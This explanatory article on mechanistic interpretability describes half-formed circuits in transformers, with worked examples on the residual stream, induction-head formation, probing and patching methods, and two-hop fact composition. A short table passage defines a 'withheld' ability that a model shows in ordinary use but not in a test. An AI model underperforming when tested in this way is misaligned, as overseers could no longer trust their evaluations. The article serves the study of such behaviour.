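# Half-formed circuits in neural networks, where a model computes something it never learned to use

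## What a half-formed circuit is

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training process adjusts the weights step by step until the program's outputs fit the training data. The people who build a network choose the training process but not what the finished weights compute, and they often don't know what that is. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research in which researchers try to find out by examining the network's internals. They usually explain what a network does in terms of circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out one computation.

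A half-formed circuit computes a piece of information and writes it into the network's internal state, but the part that would use the information is missing or too weak to affect the output. A user cannot tell such a network from one that never computed the information, because both fail at the task. The difference helps predict what a network could do after a small change, since a network with a half-formed circuit needs only a working connection, while one without the computation has to learn it from the beginning.

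### How a transformer stores and moves information

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score as the possible next one. At each token position it keeps a running list of numbers, hundreds of them in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. A list of numbers like this is a vector, and this particular vector is the residual stream. It begins as a vector that stands for the token itself. The text then passes through a series of layers, and each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after any layer as a sum:

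stream = token vector + everything the attention heads have added + everything the feed-forward neurons have added

Layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, so a component can write something that nothing reads. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out this way of describing transformers and noted that information stays in the stream until a later layer deletes it. The paper also reported hints that some components do delete information, probably because room in the stream is scarce. A single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers.

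Attention heads move information from one position to another. A head computes a query at the current token and a key at each token it can attend to. It then takes the dot product of the query with each key, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A higher total gives a token a larger share of the head's attention, and the shares add up to one. The head uses these shares to compute a weighted sum of another vector from each token, the value, and adds a transformed version of that sum to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues showed that the query-key part, which determines where the head attends, is separable from the value-output part, which determines what it copies. A head can therefore attend to the right place and copy something useless, or the reverse.

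Feed-forward neurons work on one position at a time. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream and its input vector. If the result is high enough, the neuron fires and adds its output vector to the stream, scaled by how strongly it fired.

The last step of the network also reads from the residual stream. Every vocabulary token has a vector, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector with the final state of the stream. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) points out that if most directions in the stream line up only weakly with these vocabulary vectors, measurements taken from the output will miss much of the computation in those directions.

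### Measuring a connection

The write side of a circuit consists of the components that compute a piece of information and add it to the residual stream. The read side consists of the later components that use that information to produce behaviour, including the attention that moves it to the position where it is used.

Suppose a writer adds a vector u to the stream, and a reader responds along a vector v. The rest of the stream is x. The reader computes

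v·(x + u) = v·x + v·u

and the last term, v·u, is the writer's entire direct effect on that reader.

This can fail even in a stream of only three numbers. Suppose the writer adds u = (8, 6, 0) whenever the text mentions a river, and the reader responds along v = (0, 0, 1), so it registers only the third number. The writer's signal is strong, with a length of 10, but v·u = 0×8 + 0×6 + 1×0 = 0. If the rest of the stream is (0, 0, 2), the reader receives 2 whether or not the text mentions a river. An outside tool that takes the dot product of the stream with (0.8, 0.6, 0) gets 10 with the river and 0 without it, so the information is easy to measure even though it has no effect on this reader.

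If the reader turns by slightly less than six degrees, to v = (0.08, 0.06, 0.995), its dot product with u becomes 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The reader then receives 2.99 with the river and 1.99 without, although nothing on the write side has changed. When a reader starts at right angles to u and turns straight towards it, v·u equals the length of u times the sine of the angle, so a small turn can produce a strong signal when u is long. A half-formed circuit may therefore be close to a working one, though training may never make that turn.

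Real networks need more than one multiplication. Elhage and colleagues multiply all the output weights of one layer by all the input weights of a later one, which gives a table of such dot products. They call the entries virtual weights. If the writer and reader sit at different token positions, attention also has to carry the signal between them. For that case, Barez and colleagues multiply three quantities: how active the writer is, how well its vector matches the reader's, and how much of a change at the writer's position reaches the reader's. If no head attends to the right position, the writer has no effect on the reader, even when u and v match perfectly.

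A dot product of zero between one writer and one reader also proves little about the network as a whole. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) explains that every later component can in principle read what any earlier one wrote, so the information may travel through an intermediary. A dot product slightly above zero may just be interference between unrelated signals that share a crowded stream.

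### A complete circuit, and the same circuit without its second head

If each word is one token, a transformer given the text "Marta Okafor signed the lease. Next morning Marta" can predict "Okafor" next, even if the name never occurred in its training data. It does this with a circuit of two attention heads. Elhage and colleagues worked out the circuit in small models, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) later studied it in larger ones.

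The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head, which attends at every position to the token just before and copies that token's identity into the stream. At "Okafor", the stream therefore holds both the word itself and a mark that amounts to "preceded by Marta". The head in the later layer is the induction head. At the second "Marta", its query matches keys that contain this mark, so it attends to "Okafor" and copies that word forward, raising its score as the next token.

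Several checks support this account. Induction heads also work on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. They do not occur in models with one attention layer, since an induction head needs the output of an earlier layer. Elhage and colleagues also measured the link between heads directly by extending the dot-product measure to whole weight matrices, and found that the induction heads' keys use the previous-token head's output. A software bug had distorted their original diagram of the links between heads. The corrected diagram keeps this link and adds others, including one from two of the induction heads to a head that attends to the last several tokens.

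Without the induction head, the previous-token head still writes "preceded by Marta" into the residual stream at "Okafor". But at the second "Marta", nothing uses that information to find "Okafor" and copy it forward, so the model predicts whatever tends to follow "Marta" in general.

The circuit can also break when the second head is present but its keys do not respond to the mark. Suppose the head can attend to ten positions, and in the working circuit the right one scores 4 while the others score 0. Softmax, which raises *e* to each score and divides each result by their total, gives the right position 86% of the attention. If the mark has no effect on the keys, all ten positions score the same and each gets 10%, so the head copies an equal blend of all ten.

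The previous-token head can still be useful in either of these broken versions. Elhage and colleagues found a head that attends to the present or previous token in a one-layer model, which has no later heads. Such a head's output goes straight to the vocabulary scores and can help with ordinary word prediction. A circuit is half-formed with respect to a particular task, and its writer may still serve another task well.

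### Probing, ablation and patching

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read information from a model's activations, the numbers that the network produces as it runs. The researcher records activations for many inputs, labels each input (river or no river), fits a simple function that predicts the label from the activations, and tests it on new inputs. If the predictions are accurate, the information is decodable. The vector (0.8, 0.6, 0) in the example above was a probe. Probing does not change the model, so it cannot show whether the model uses the information.

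Ablation removes or neutralises a component or a direction, for example by setting it to zero or to its average value, and measures what the model loses. The reverse experiment keeps a circuit and neutralises everything else, to see whether the circuit is enough. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of a behaviour. Any removal also does some general damage, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared each ablation with the removal of a random set of components of the same size. Across six tasks and five models, removing circuits made of heads and whole feed-forward blocks did more damage than removing the random sets for most tasks. Yet removing another task's circuit hurt almost as much as removing the task's own, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points under one method of finding circuits and 5.4 under another. Circuits of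 single neurons were more specific to their tasks but varied greatly between examples. A drop in performance after an ablation is therefore weak evidence about what the missing part did.

Activation patching means replacing an internal activation with one from another run, layer or position and observing the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a simple case. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activation, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that component matters for recalling where a landmark is. A model causally uses information when changing that information inside the model changes the output accordingly. Patching tests this more directly than ablation does, because the researcher can predict which new answer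 should appear. Path patching, a refinement, changes only what one chosen component receives from another and holds the other attention heads fixed. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) used it to trace circuits backwards from the output, one connection at a time.

### Three tests, and why each needs the others

To show that a circuit is half-formed, a researcher must establish that the network computes the information, that changing it does not alter the network's ordinary output, and that adding a route from the information to the output makes the information useful. Each finding on its own can be explained without a half-formed circuit.

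A successful probe is the usual evidence that a network computes something, but it is easy to get. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) probed a transformer trained on a task with a known formula for the answer, looking for the formula's intermediate quantities. The probes recovered one quantity perfectly and others almost perfectly, but several were already substantially decodable before training, when the weights were random. The input contained the information needed to calculate these quantities, and the random network passed it along in a form that a simple classifier could combine. Probe results should therefore at least be compared with those from the untrained network.

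If interfering with information leaves the output unchanged, the network may not be using that information, but the information may also be absent from that location, or the network may have a spare route. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) trained two models, each with two routes between the same components, so that either route could sustain performance without the other. When the experimenters transplanted contents from another input into one route, 76 outputs in one model and 134 in the other shifted to the answer that combined the two inputs, compared with 3 and 2 for matched noise. The models were using that route even though they could perform without it. Swapping the information for different information is therefore a better test of disuse than deleting it.

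The result of an intervention also depends on where in the network the researcher makes it. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) left one layer's contribution in the residual stream while later layers read it, then subtracted it just before the final readout. In 12 of 17 models the predictions stayed nearly the same, with an average agreement of 97.6%, because later layers had already absorbed the information. A researcher who tested only at the end of the network would have wrongly concluded that the model ignored it.

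Supplying a route can be the most misleading of the three tests, although it looks the most convincing. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that has three internal units. It turns an input x into (x, 0, x), then computes its output as 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, which gives back x. Only the third unit carries the signal, because the network ignores the first when computing its output and the second is always 0. If we run the network on 1, the units are (1, 0, 1). We then patch in activations from a run on 5, but only along the diagonal direction that mixes the first two units equally. The units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2×2 + 1 = 5. The patch works as if the diagonal carried the signal, although neither of the units on it contributes to the output when the network runs normally.

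They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Patching one direction in a feed-forward layer cut the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer did not reduce it at all. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports other researchers' reply that such effects can still be meaningful. That reply has some merit for half-formed circuits, because the test is meant to create a pathway that the network lacks, so it is not a flaw that the pathway is artificial. However, a successful patch does not show that the network was already using the information.

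A new route may also supply the ability itself. A large extra component trained to read the stream may work out the answer from the raw input, without using what the write side produced. To reduce this risk, the route should be too simple to do the computation itself, and the researcher should check that it fails or gives a different answer after swapping the written information for something else.

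### Four conditions behind one wrong answer

A model that fails at a task may be in any of four conditions, and the failure itself does not distinguish them.

| Condition | Write side | Read side | What would bring the ability out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Does not compute the information | Irrelevant | Teaching the computation |
| Half-formed | Works | Missing or too weak | Supplying or strengthening a route |
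| Suppressed | Works | Works, but another mechanism overrides the result | Removing or bypassing that mechanism |
| Withheld | Works | Works, and delivers the result in some circumstances but not in others | Changing the circumstances |

Refusal in chat assistants is the familiar example of suppression. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, although Barez and colleagues warn that this may be only one of several ways a model represents refusal. A single attention head can also suppress an answer. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Medium short texts that introduce two people, mention one of them again as the giver of something, and break off where the other's name should follow. They found a head that attends to the repeated name and lowers its score. Removing such a component raises the suppressed answer's score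 again, whereas a half-formed circuit has no suppressing component to remove.

A withheld ability is one that the model shows in ordinary use but not in some other situation, such as a test. Some internal mechanism has to produce that difference, so withholding may look much like suppression at the level of components. The difference is that the content of a request triggers suppression, while the situation in which the request arrives triggers withholding.

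In the opposite case, the network can respond to a signal but never produces one. The second unit in the three-unit network is an example. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction dormant, because changing it would change the output, but it does not vary in normal operation. The first unit, by contrast, is causally disconnected, so no value placed there has any effect.

Merullo and colleagues found something close to the mirror case in a working language model. They gave GPT-2 Medium short lists of coloured objects and asked for the colour of one. The model always named a colour from the list but was right only 49.6% of the time. In the task with names, three "inhibition" heads make later heads attend less to the wrong candidate. In the colour task, these heads were active but spread their signal over right and wrong colours alike, and a fourth head, which lowers scores, was mostly inactive.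 When the researchers forced all four heads to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes, and the later heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names.

That figure shows that the later components work when they get a good signal. It doesn't show that the model had the answer all along, because the researchers had to know the wrong colours to point the heads at them. They guess that the cause is timing. The heads that gather information about the question are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the signal may not be complete by the time the inhibition heads need it.

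## How the parts of a circuit come together in training

### A circuit with two weights

The smallest network with a writer and a reader has two weights. It multiplies its input x by w, the writer, and multiplies the result by r, the reader:

output = r·w·x

Training compares the output with a target y and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error. Half the squared error is a common choice:

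L = ½(y − r·w·x)²

Each training step then changes every weight slightly so as to lower the loss. The size and direction of the change come from the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Here the gradients are

∂L/∂r = −(y − r·w·x)·w·x

∂L/∂w = −(y − r·w·x)·r·x

The gradient on the reader's weight, r, is proportional to the writer's weight, w, and the gradient on w is proportional to r, so each weight changes quickly only if the other is already large.

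In this example, x and y are both 1, and each training step changes each weight by −0.1 times its gradient. If the writer works and the reader is missing (w = 1, r = 0), the reader's gradient starts at −1, and r rises to 0.1 in one step. The output passes 0.5 after 6 steps and reaches 0.76 after 10. If both weights are present but weak, at 0.01 each, both gradients start at about −0.01. The output is only 0.0007 after 10 steps and doesn't pass 0.5 until step 48. If both weights are exactly zero, neither ever changes.

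The slow run also looks more sudden than it is. Both weights grow by close to 10% a step for the first 30 steps, but the output is only 0.03 at step 30. It reaches 0.09 at step 36 and 0.51 at step 48.

In the fast run, the writer's gradient starts at zero because r is zero, so something other than this task must have built the writer. The run also suggests that half-formed circuits should be short-lived, since the missing reader grows as soon as the training data contain examples that need it.

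Attention makes a reader harder to learn. Suppose the reader is an attention head that divides its attention between two positions. It gives a share a to the position that holds the writer's information, and the other position contributes nothing, so the output is a·w·x. Training cannot change a directly. It changes the score s that produces a through softmax, a = e^s/(e^s + 1), and a changes with s at a rate of a(1 − a). The gradient is therefore

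∂L/∂s = −(y − a·w·x)·w·x·a(1 − a)

When the head splits its attention evenly between two positions, the last factor is 0.25. At a share of 1% it is 0.0099, and at 0.01% it is 0.0001, which is 2,500 times smaller than for the even split. A route that gets almost no attention is therefore hard to learn, even when the writer works perfectly. This is less of a problem for a newly initialised head, which spreads its attention roughly evenly. With ten positions, each gets about 10% and the factor is about 0.09.

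Many optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes, enlarge gradients that are consistently small, so these figures overstate the delay for a head that has only one thing to learn. The delay becomes serious when other training examples produce much larger gradients that move the same head's weights in other directions.

### How induction heads form

Much of the evidence about how circuits form comes from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues observed that in-context learning, the use of earlier text in a prompt to predict later text, improves abruptly early in training, but only in models with more than one layer. To test whether induction heads were responsible, they changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one. This gives every head the information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. One-layer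 models then developed in-context learning too, and deeper models developed it earlier. This is like starting the two-weight network with w = 1.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, examined the parts of the circuit in more detail. They trained two-layer models on sequences of two labeled handwritten characters, followed by a third character of the same class as one of the first two. The labels changed at random between sequences, so a model had to find the matching character and copy its label. The models first settled at 50% accuracy, dividing their predictions evenly between the two labels in the sequence. After a long plateau, their accuracy rose quickly to 99.99%.

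Singh and colleagues looked for the cause of the plateau by holding chosen parts of the computation at ideal values throughout training and watching how the rest learned, a method they call clamping. Giving the model perfect previous-token attention from the start did not change the shape of the learning curve much. Supplying the first layer's full output shortened the transition from about 200,000 training iterations to 75,000, but it was still sudden. Learning became smooth only when they also supplied one of the induction head's two operations, either matching the current token against the keys or copying the chosen value.

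The circuit has one part on the write side and two on the read side, matching and copying. The read side depends on the product of its two parts, so even when the write side works perfectly, each develops slowly until the other works. Matching and copying also depend on different features of the data. More classes of character slowed matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching.

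The sudden rise can happen without a sudden change in the data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training. The heads kept developing even when the experimenters hid 95% of the examples in the window where the heads normally appear. This fits the slow run of the two-weight network, in which steady growth produces an output that seems to jump.

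The set of heads in the circuit can change after it forms. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models with about a billion active parameters or more: OLMoE and one model each from Pythia and OLMo, two families whose developers publish snapshots from throughout training. Induction appeared after about 6 billion tokens in the Pythia model and 10 billion in the OLMo model, but different heads carried it out later. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads at first gave the right position 165 and 156 times the baseline attention, but only 3 and 1 times by the end. A head losing its function therefore doesn't prove that the circuit is broken. A head can also contribute even if removing it does little harm. When Singh and colleagues removed their strongest induction head, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point because weaker heads made up for it.

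### When incomplete progress does not help

*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) makes a stronger claim than the one the two-weight network illustrates. It argues that a capability appears when all the missing parts of its circuit form together, and that a circuit missing only one part provides no benefit.

Dong tests this with a parity task. A small transformer reads random zeros and ones. At a query, it must predict whether the number of ones at K particular positions in the preceding window is odd or even. The other positions in the window are distractors. With K = 3 and the bits 1, 0 and 1, the count is two, so the answer is "even". A network that reads only the first two bits is right half the time, because the third bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Dong proves that any solution based on only some of the K bits does no better than chance, and that on average the gradient does not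 move the network towards such a solution.

From this starting point, Dong proposes a law for how fast a circuit forms:

rate = N · ν · σ(c) · e^(−βK) − D

N is the number of places where a missing part could form, such as uncommitted attention heads, and ν is how often training makes an attempt. The term σ(c) is the push from the data, which depends on the share c of relevant examples. D is the rate at which training destroys what has formed. The exponential comes from elementary probability. If each missing part forms in a given attempt with probability p, independently of the others, then K parts form together with probability p^K, which equals e^(−βK) when β = −ln p. With p = 1/10, three missing parts need about a thousand attempts on average. To apply this to real training, Dong assumes that training explores enough between attempts for the mathematics of rare random events to hold,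 and acknowledges that nobody has proved this for transformers.

If the law holds, the waiting time should depend on how many parts are missing and not on the size of the whole circuit. Dong tested this by training networks in stages until they had some of the parts, then giving them the full task. Networks with three parts missing took a median of 4,550 steps when the circuit had three parts in total, 6,225 when it had four and 5,412 when it had five. The longest median wait was 1.37 times the shortest, whereas waits for circuits built from nothing rose about 13-fold across the grid. This supports the law only loosely, because the 95% intervals for the three medians all include the range from 1,275 to 8,050 steps, and the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of circuit size. The protocol also affected the results, since parts already built decayed unless training kept using them,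 and the practice that preserved them sometimes interfered with the new task.

Dong then looked for the same all-or-nothing behaviour in Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters, testing seven capabilities that included copying, counting and making verbs agree with their subjects. In 32 combinations of model, training stage and capability, at least two heads were each necessary. Removing one of these heads left a median of 17% of the capability, while removing a random other head left 100%. If each head had contributed its own share, between 50% and 83% would have remained, but every combination kept less than predicted for it.

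This is good evidence that the finished circuits need all their parts, but weaker evidence about how they formed. Dong counted a head as a part only if removing it did severe damage, so the selection rule guarantees some of the result. The test also stops working once a capability spreads over redundant heads. By the end of training in the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models, no single head was necessary for copying.

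Dong withdrew two results. The first came from an earlier task in which the network had to add up the K preceding tokens. When two neighbouring positions both followed this rule, the network could instead double the last token and subtract the one K + 1 places back, which takes two inputs however large K is. Tests on positions where this shortcut fails showed that networks learned the true sum for K = 2 and the shortcut for K = 3 and above, so Dong stopped using those results to measure the added difficulty per part. The second was a prediction that heads are taken up by other functions at a constant rate, which would have made the deadline for learning a new skill depend on the logarithm of the number of heads. The measured rate fell about 15-fold over training. The remaining results come from two model families with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and several comparisons have only two or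 three runs.

### Early parts and late circuits

Previous-token heads form before induction heads. Training can reward them that early, even if an incomplete circuit does nothing for its task, because they also help with ordinary word prediction, as in the one-layer model. Dong accepts this and applies the all-or-nothing rule only to the last step, after the parts that are useful on their own have formed.

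Dong cites mathematical proofs that the number of examples training needs grows in proportion to the number of inputs when each added piece brings its own improvement, but with the square of the number of inputs when three pieces must come together before anything improves. For 100 inputs, that means about 100 examples in the first case and 10,000 in the second, up to constant factors. The proofs cover simpler networks, not transformers.

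The final step seems to be much easier in real models than in the parity task, where each additional part multiplied the waiting time by at least 11. In Pythia, Dong's estimate of β is about 0.23, which means each part multiplies the waiting time by 1.26, and an induction head takes only 1.24 times as long to appear as the previous-token head. That ratio, measured on five models, predicted when induction would appear in six others with a median error of 5%. The half-formed stage is therefore brief when the data strongly favour the complete circuit.

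In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) observed a circuit at that stage when they trained models on the same data in two orders. At one point in training, the previous-token step was usable under both orders, but the matching step had barely begun to form under the ordinary order. The matching step formed sooner when examples that exercised it were placed early in training. In a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the reordered run also reached the ordinary run's final loss after 82 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, though this comparison used only one run per order.

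The best-documented reason a model computes information it doesn't use for one task is that it uses the information for another. The information may also be a by-product. A head that copies a word's vector so that a later layer can predict the next word also copies whatever else the vector contains, perhaps including whether the word is capitalised. Some information can also be decoded before any training, as the probes of an untrained transformer showed.

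Training does not always produce by-products. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied prompts that attach made-up labels to example sentences and ask for the label of a new sentence. In pretrained models they found a gate, which is a signal in the residual stream that indicates some label has occurred more than once and leads later heads to read the labels. They then trained a transformer of 3.4 million parameters on a similar task, and no gate appeared in any of six runs. A direction fitted to distinguish prompts with a repeated label from prompts without one was right 45–62% of the time at the position where the model answers, close to chance. Reading the labels always gave the right answer in that training data, so a gate had no use.

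Gao and Gao next made the answer unpredictable whenever no label repeated. Four of five runs learned the task, and all four developed a gate. The direction now indicated whether any label repeated with 81–100% accuracy, and adding or subtracting it changed the answers substantially in three of the four runs. The input had always contained this information, but the network represented it in this form only once the training data made it useful, and without such data the gate was absent rather than half-formed.

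The same paper shows how hard it is to classify a missing skill from behaviour. OLMo-2 could already copy a repeated label at the first published checkpoint. Matching labels by the class of the sentence came last. The 7-billion-parameter model could do it by 630 billion tokens, but the 1-billion-parameter model never could, even after 4 trillion. Since this comparison measured only behaviour, the smaller model may lack the writers as well as the readers.

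### Why a missing reader can stay missing

The reader in the two-weight network is free to learn, but heads in a real network may already be used for something else. Dong took Pythia-70M networks without working induction and trained them first on plain text, which did not produce induction by itself, and then added passages that repeat. When Dong added the repeats immediately, induction appeared after an average of 506 steps. After 600 steps of plain text, it took 1,108 steps, and after 3,600, it did not appear within another 4,400. Ordinary monitoring would not have shown the problem, because the loss on held-out text kept falling, from 5.46 to 1.63.

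During the same wait, the previous-token head continued to grow stronger, but according to Dong, too few heads could still take on a new role. The heads' attention had become more concentrated, and when a head's attention is concentrated, a(1 − a) is tiny for every position it ignores.

The repair supports this explanation. Dong made four versions of each of six such networks and trained them all on the mix with repeats. The unaltered version never learned induction. Resetting the query and key weights to random values, which erases what the heads had learned about where to attend, restored learning in 6 of 6 runs. Resetting the value and output weights, which determine what heads copy, restored it in 0 of 6. Resetting the whole attention block worked in 6 of 6, so the query and key weights accounted for the entire benefit. In a smaller synthetic network, resetting the query and key weights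 made learning about four times faster, while resetting the value and output weights made it slower than with no reset.

The results locate the obstacle in attention routes, but they do not show that these networks had a working writer and needed only a reader. The reset covered query and key weights as a group, including those of heads on the write side. When Dong instead added fresh heads to networks that could no longer learn induction, the heads had to be in both layers. Adding them to a single layer failed in all 6 attempts.

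More relevant data can overcome the obstacle, but only when it makes up a large share of the training data. One network that no longer learned induction on its original data mix began to recover when repeated passages made up about 71% of the data, but not at shares up to 69%. In healthy 70-million-parameter networks, induction appeared in none of 12 runs at shares up to 26%, and in 4 of 5 runs at 28%.

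A low share of relevant text does little harm unless other skills compete for the network's attention heads. When Dong diluted a synthetic task eightfold with random tokens, the network took no longer to learn it, because random tokens offer nothing else to learn. Diluting the task with 24 other copying skills, more than the network had heads for, slowed learning steeply and eventually prevented it. Natural text is more like the second case.

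A circuit can also compete with another solution to the same task. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes small networks that either memorise their training patterns or develop an induction head, with few cases in between. If a network learns which solution to rely on faster than it learns the solutions themselves, a slight early lead decides the outcome, even when the other solution would eventually have been better. Slowing only the learning of the induction solution moved the point at which networks switched from one outcome to the other.

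A reader can also disappear after it has formed. Dong trained circuits in small networks and then reduced the share of data that used them. All eight survived when the share was 2% and five survived at 0.5%, but at zero all were gone within 200 steps. Some parts of a circuit are also more robust than others. In Pythia, previous-token heads withstood 5.3 to 6.4 times as much random noise in the weights as induction did, and at three model sizes, one noise level destroyed induction but left the previous-token head working. A circuit that looks half-formed may therefore be the remains of a complete one, and a researcher cannot tell the difference from the final model alone.

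Late training may also favour some writers over others. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, start from the matrix version of the two gradient formulas above, in which a matrix's gradient combines the incoming activation with the error signal from later layers. Query and key matrices take the residual stream as input, so their updates tend to follow directions in which the stream already varies strongly. Across 14 comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions, the 50 strongest directions accounted for about twice as much of the change in these matrices as expected by chance. The matrices that write into the stream acquired their orientation much earlier. In Pythia-410M, their alignment with the directions that most affect the vocabulary scores peaked at step 1,000 of 143,000.

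A faintly written signal might therefore never be read, because updates late in training tend to favor stronger signals. The effect is modest. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, twice the share expected by chance is still only 2.4% of a change. The effect also describes where training usually makes changes, not what training can do. Fine-tuning only the query and key matrices gave 83% of the improvement from fine-tuning all the matrices, and fine-tuning only the matrices that write gave nearly all of it. Every attention head contains both kinds of matrix, so this division doesn't match the one between a circuit's write side and read side.

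Chen and colleagues address the problem by varying the training data. They distinguish three failures: the model has not formed the computation, it has not stored the content, or it has both but the content still does not control the answer. To study the third, they selected 512 facts that a model could recall from a direct cue but not within ordinary text. They trained some versions of the model further to recall the facts directly, and others to recall them within the kind of text where recall had failed. On a second kind of text, which neither group had trained on, the model preferred the right answer to a competing one 93% of the time after training in context, 84% after direct training and 82% after training on unrelated facts.

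More practice at storing a fact did little for a model that had already stored it. These facts did control the answer in one setting, so they are closer to a suppressed ability than to a half-formed one. A 350-million-parameter model given all three kinds of training in sequence did better than versions that lacked any one of them, but it still resolved only 5.3% of paired questions in which the instructions determined whether the model should answer from memory or from the supplied text.

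## Models that know two facts and cannot combine them

Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" requires combining two facts, one linking the song to John Lennon and another linking Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, the unstated item that connects the two facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) use this example in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* to illustrate a common failure. Language models usually answer such questions correctly when they can write out the middle step, but often fail when they have to answer immediately.

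Two-step questions are the best-studied candidate for a half-formed circuit because researchers can test each step separately. If a model can name the performer of *Imagine* and can name Lennon's spouse, but can't name the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*, this suggests that something between the two steps is missing. The write side would be the lookup that puts Lennon into the residual stream, and the read side would be whatever takes Lennon from the stream and looks up his spouse.

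### Four kinds of test question

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts, so they knew exactly what it had seen. The data had 2,000 entities and 200 relations, with 20 facts per entity, or 40,000 in all. Each fact was three tokens, as in "Imagine, performer, Lennon". A two-step question gave an entity and two relations, as in "Imagine, performer, spouse", and the model had to predict the final entity.

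The training data included all 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-step questions with their answers. The questions drew on only 38,000 of the facts, which can be called practised. The other 2,000 were isolated, meaning that the model saw them only on their own. The test questions were new combinations of both types:

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, looped network |
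|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | Almost 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Almost 0% | 84% |

The ordinary network memorised its training questions early but only much later began to answer questions that combined practised facts in new ways. Its accuracy on questions with an isolated first fact improved later still. When the second fact was isolated, accuracy stayed near zero even after 3.5 million training steps, although the network had learned each of these facts individually.

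The second row is good evidence that the write side works. The network answers correctly when the first fact is isolated and the second is practised, so it must be producing a usable bridge entity from the first fact. It fails when only the second fact is isolated, so the fault occurs after the bridge entity is produced.

### Where the second step fails

Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens to find the bridge entity inside the network. The logit lens applies the network's final readout to an earlier state of the residual stream, which shows what the network would predict if it stopped there. The bridge entity had a high probability by layer 5 at the position of the first relation. At the position of the second relation, the probability of the final answer started to rise only after layer 5.

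They then tested whether later layers used the layer-5 state. In the Lennon example, this meant replacing the state produced by "Imagine, performer" with the one produced by "Julian Lennon, father". Early in training the swap made the model answer incorrectly, but later it usually still answered correctly, and the share of swaps that left the answer intact rose together with accuracy on the test questions. Replacing the state with random noise reduced accuracy, so the later layers were using the state and had learned to treat Lennon the same way whichever prompt produced it.

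Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure on isolated second facts to the layer in which each lookup happens. When the network completes the single fact "Lennon, spouse", its lower layers find Ono, and its upper layers only convert that result into an output. In a two-step question, the bridge entity, Lennon, isn't available until layer 5, so layers 6 to 8 have to look up his spouse. Those layers learned this lookup for practised facts because the training questions required it. For isolated facts, only the lower layers learned it, and the computation has already passed them when the bridge entity appears.

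Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers fitted a linear function that predicts the final state from the layer-5 state. The fit was nearly perfect for single facts and clearly worse for two-step questions, as we would expect if the upper layers did more of the computation for two-step questions. In the second, they blocked the last token from attending to the earlier position that held the information, three layers at a time. For single facts, blocking the lower layers greatly reduced accuracy, while blocking layers 6 to 8 had little effect. For two-step questions, blocking the lower layers had almost no effect, while blocking layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The second experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the computation, whereas the linear fit only describes it.

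This fits the definition of a half-formed circuit, but more than a single connection is missing, because the upper layers don't have the second fact. The lower layers do, so a route from layer 5 back to the bottom of the network might help. Information in an ordinary transformer only moves upward, but researchers can create such a route by hand, as they do in back-patching.

### Two repairs

In the first repair, Zhang and colleagues took the layer-5 states that represented each isolated fact's entity and relation, fed them into layer 6, and trained layers 6 to 8 to produce the right answer. They added no new two-step questions. The training took 7,750 steps and less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the original training, and accuracy on questions with an isolated second fact rose substantially. This confirms that the fault was in the upper layers. But the extra training taught those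 layers each fact again in a new form, so the result doesn't show that the network needed only one small connection to gain the ability.

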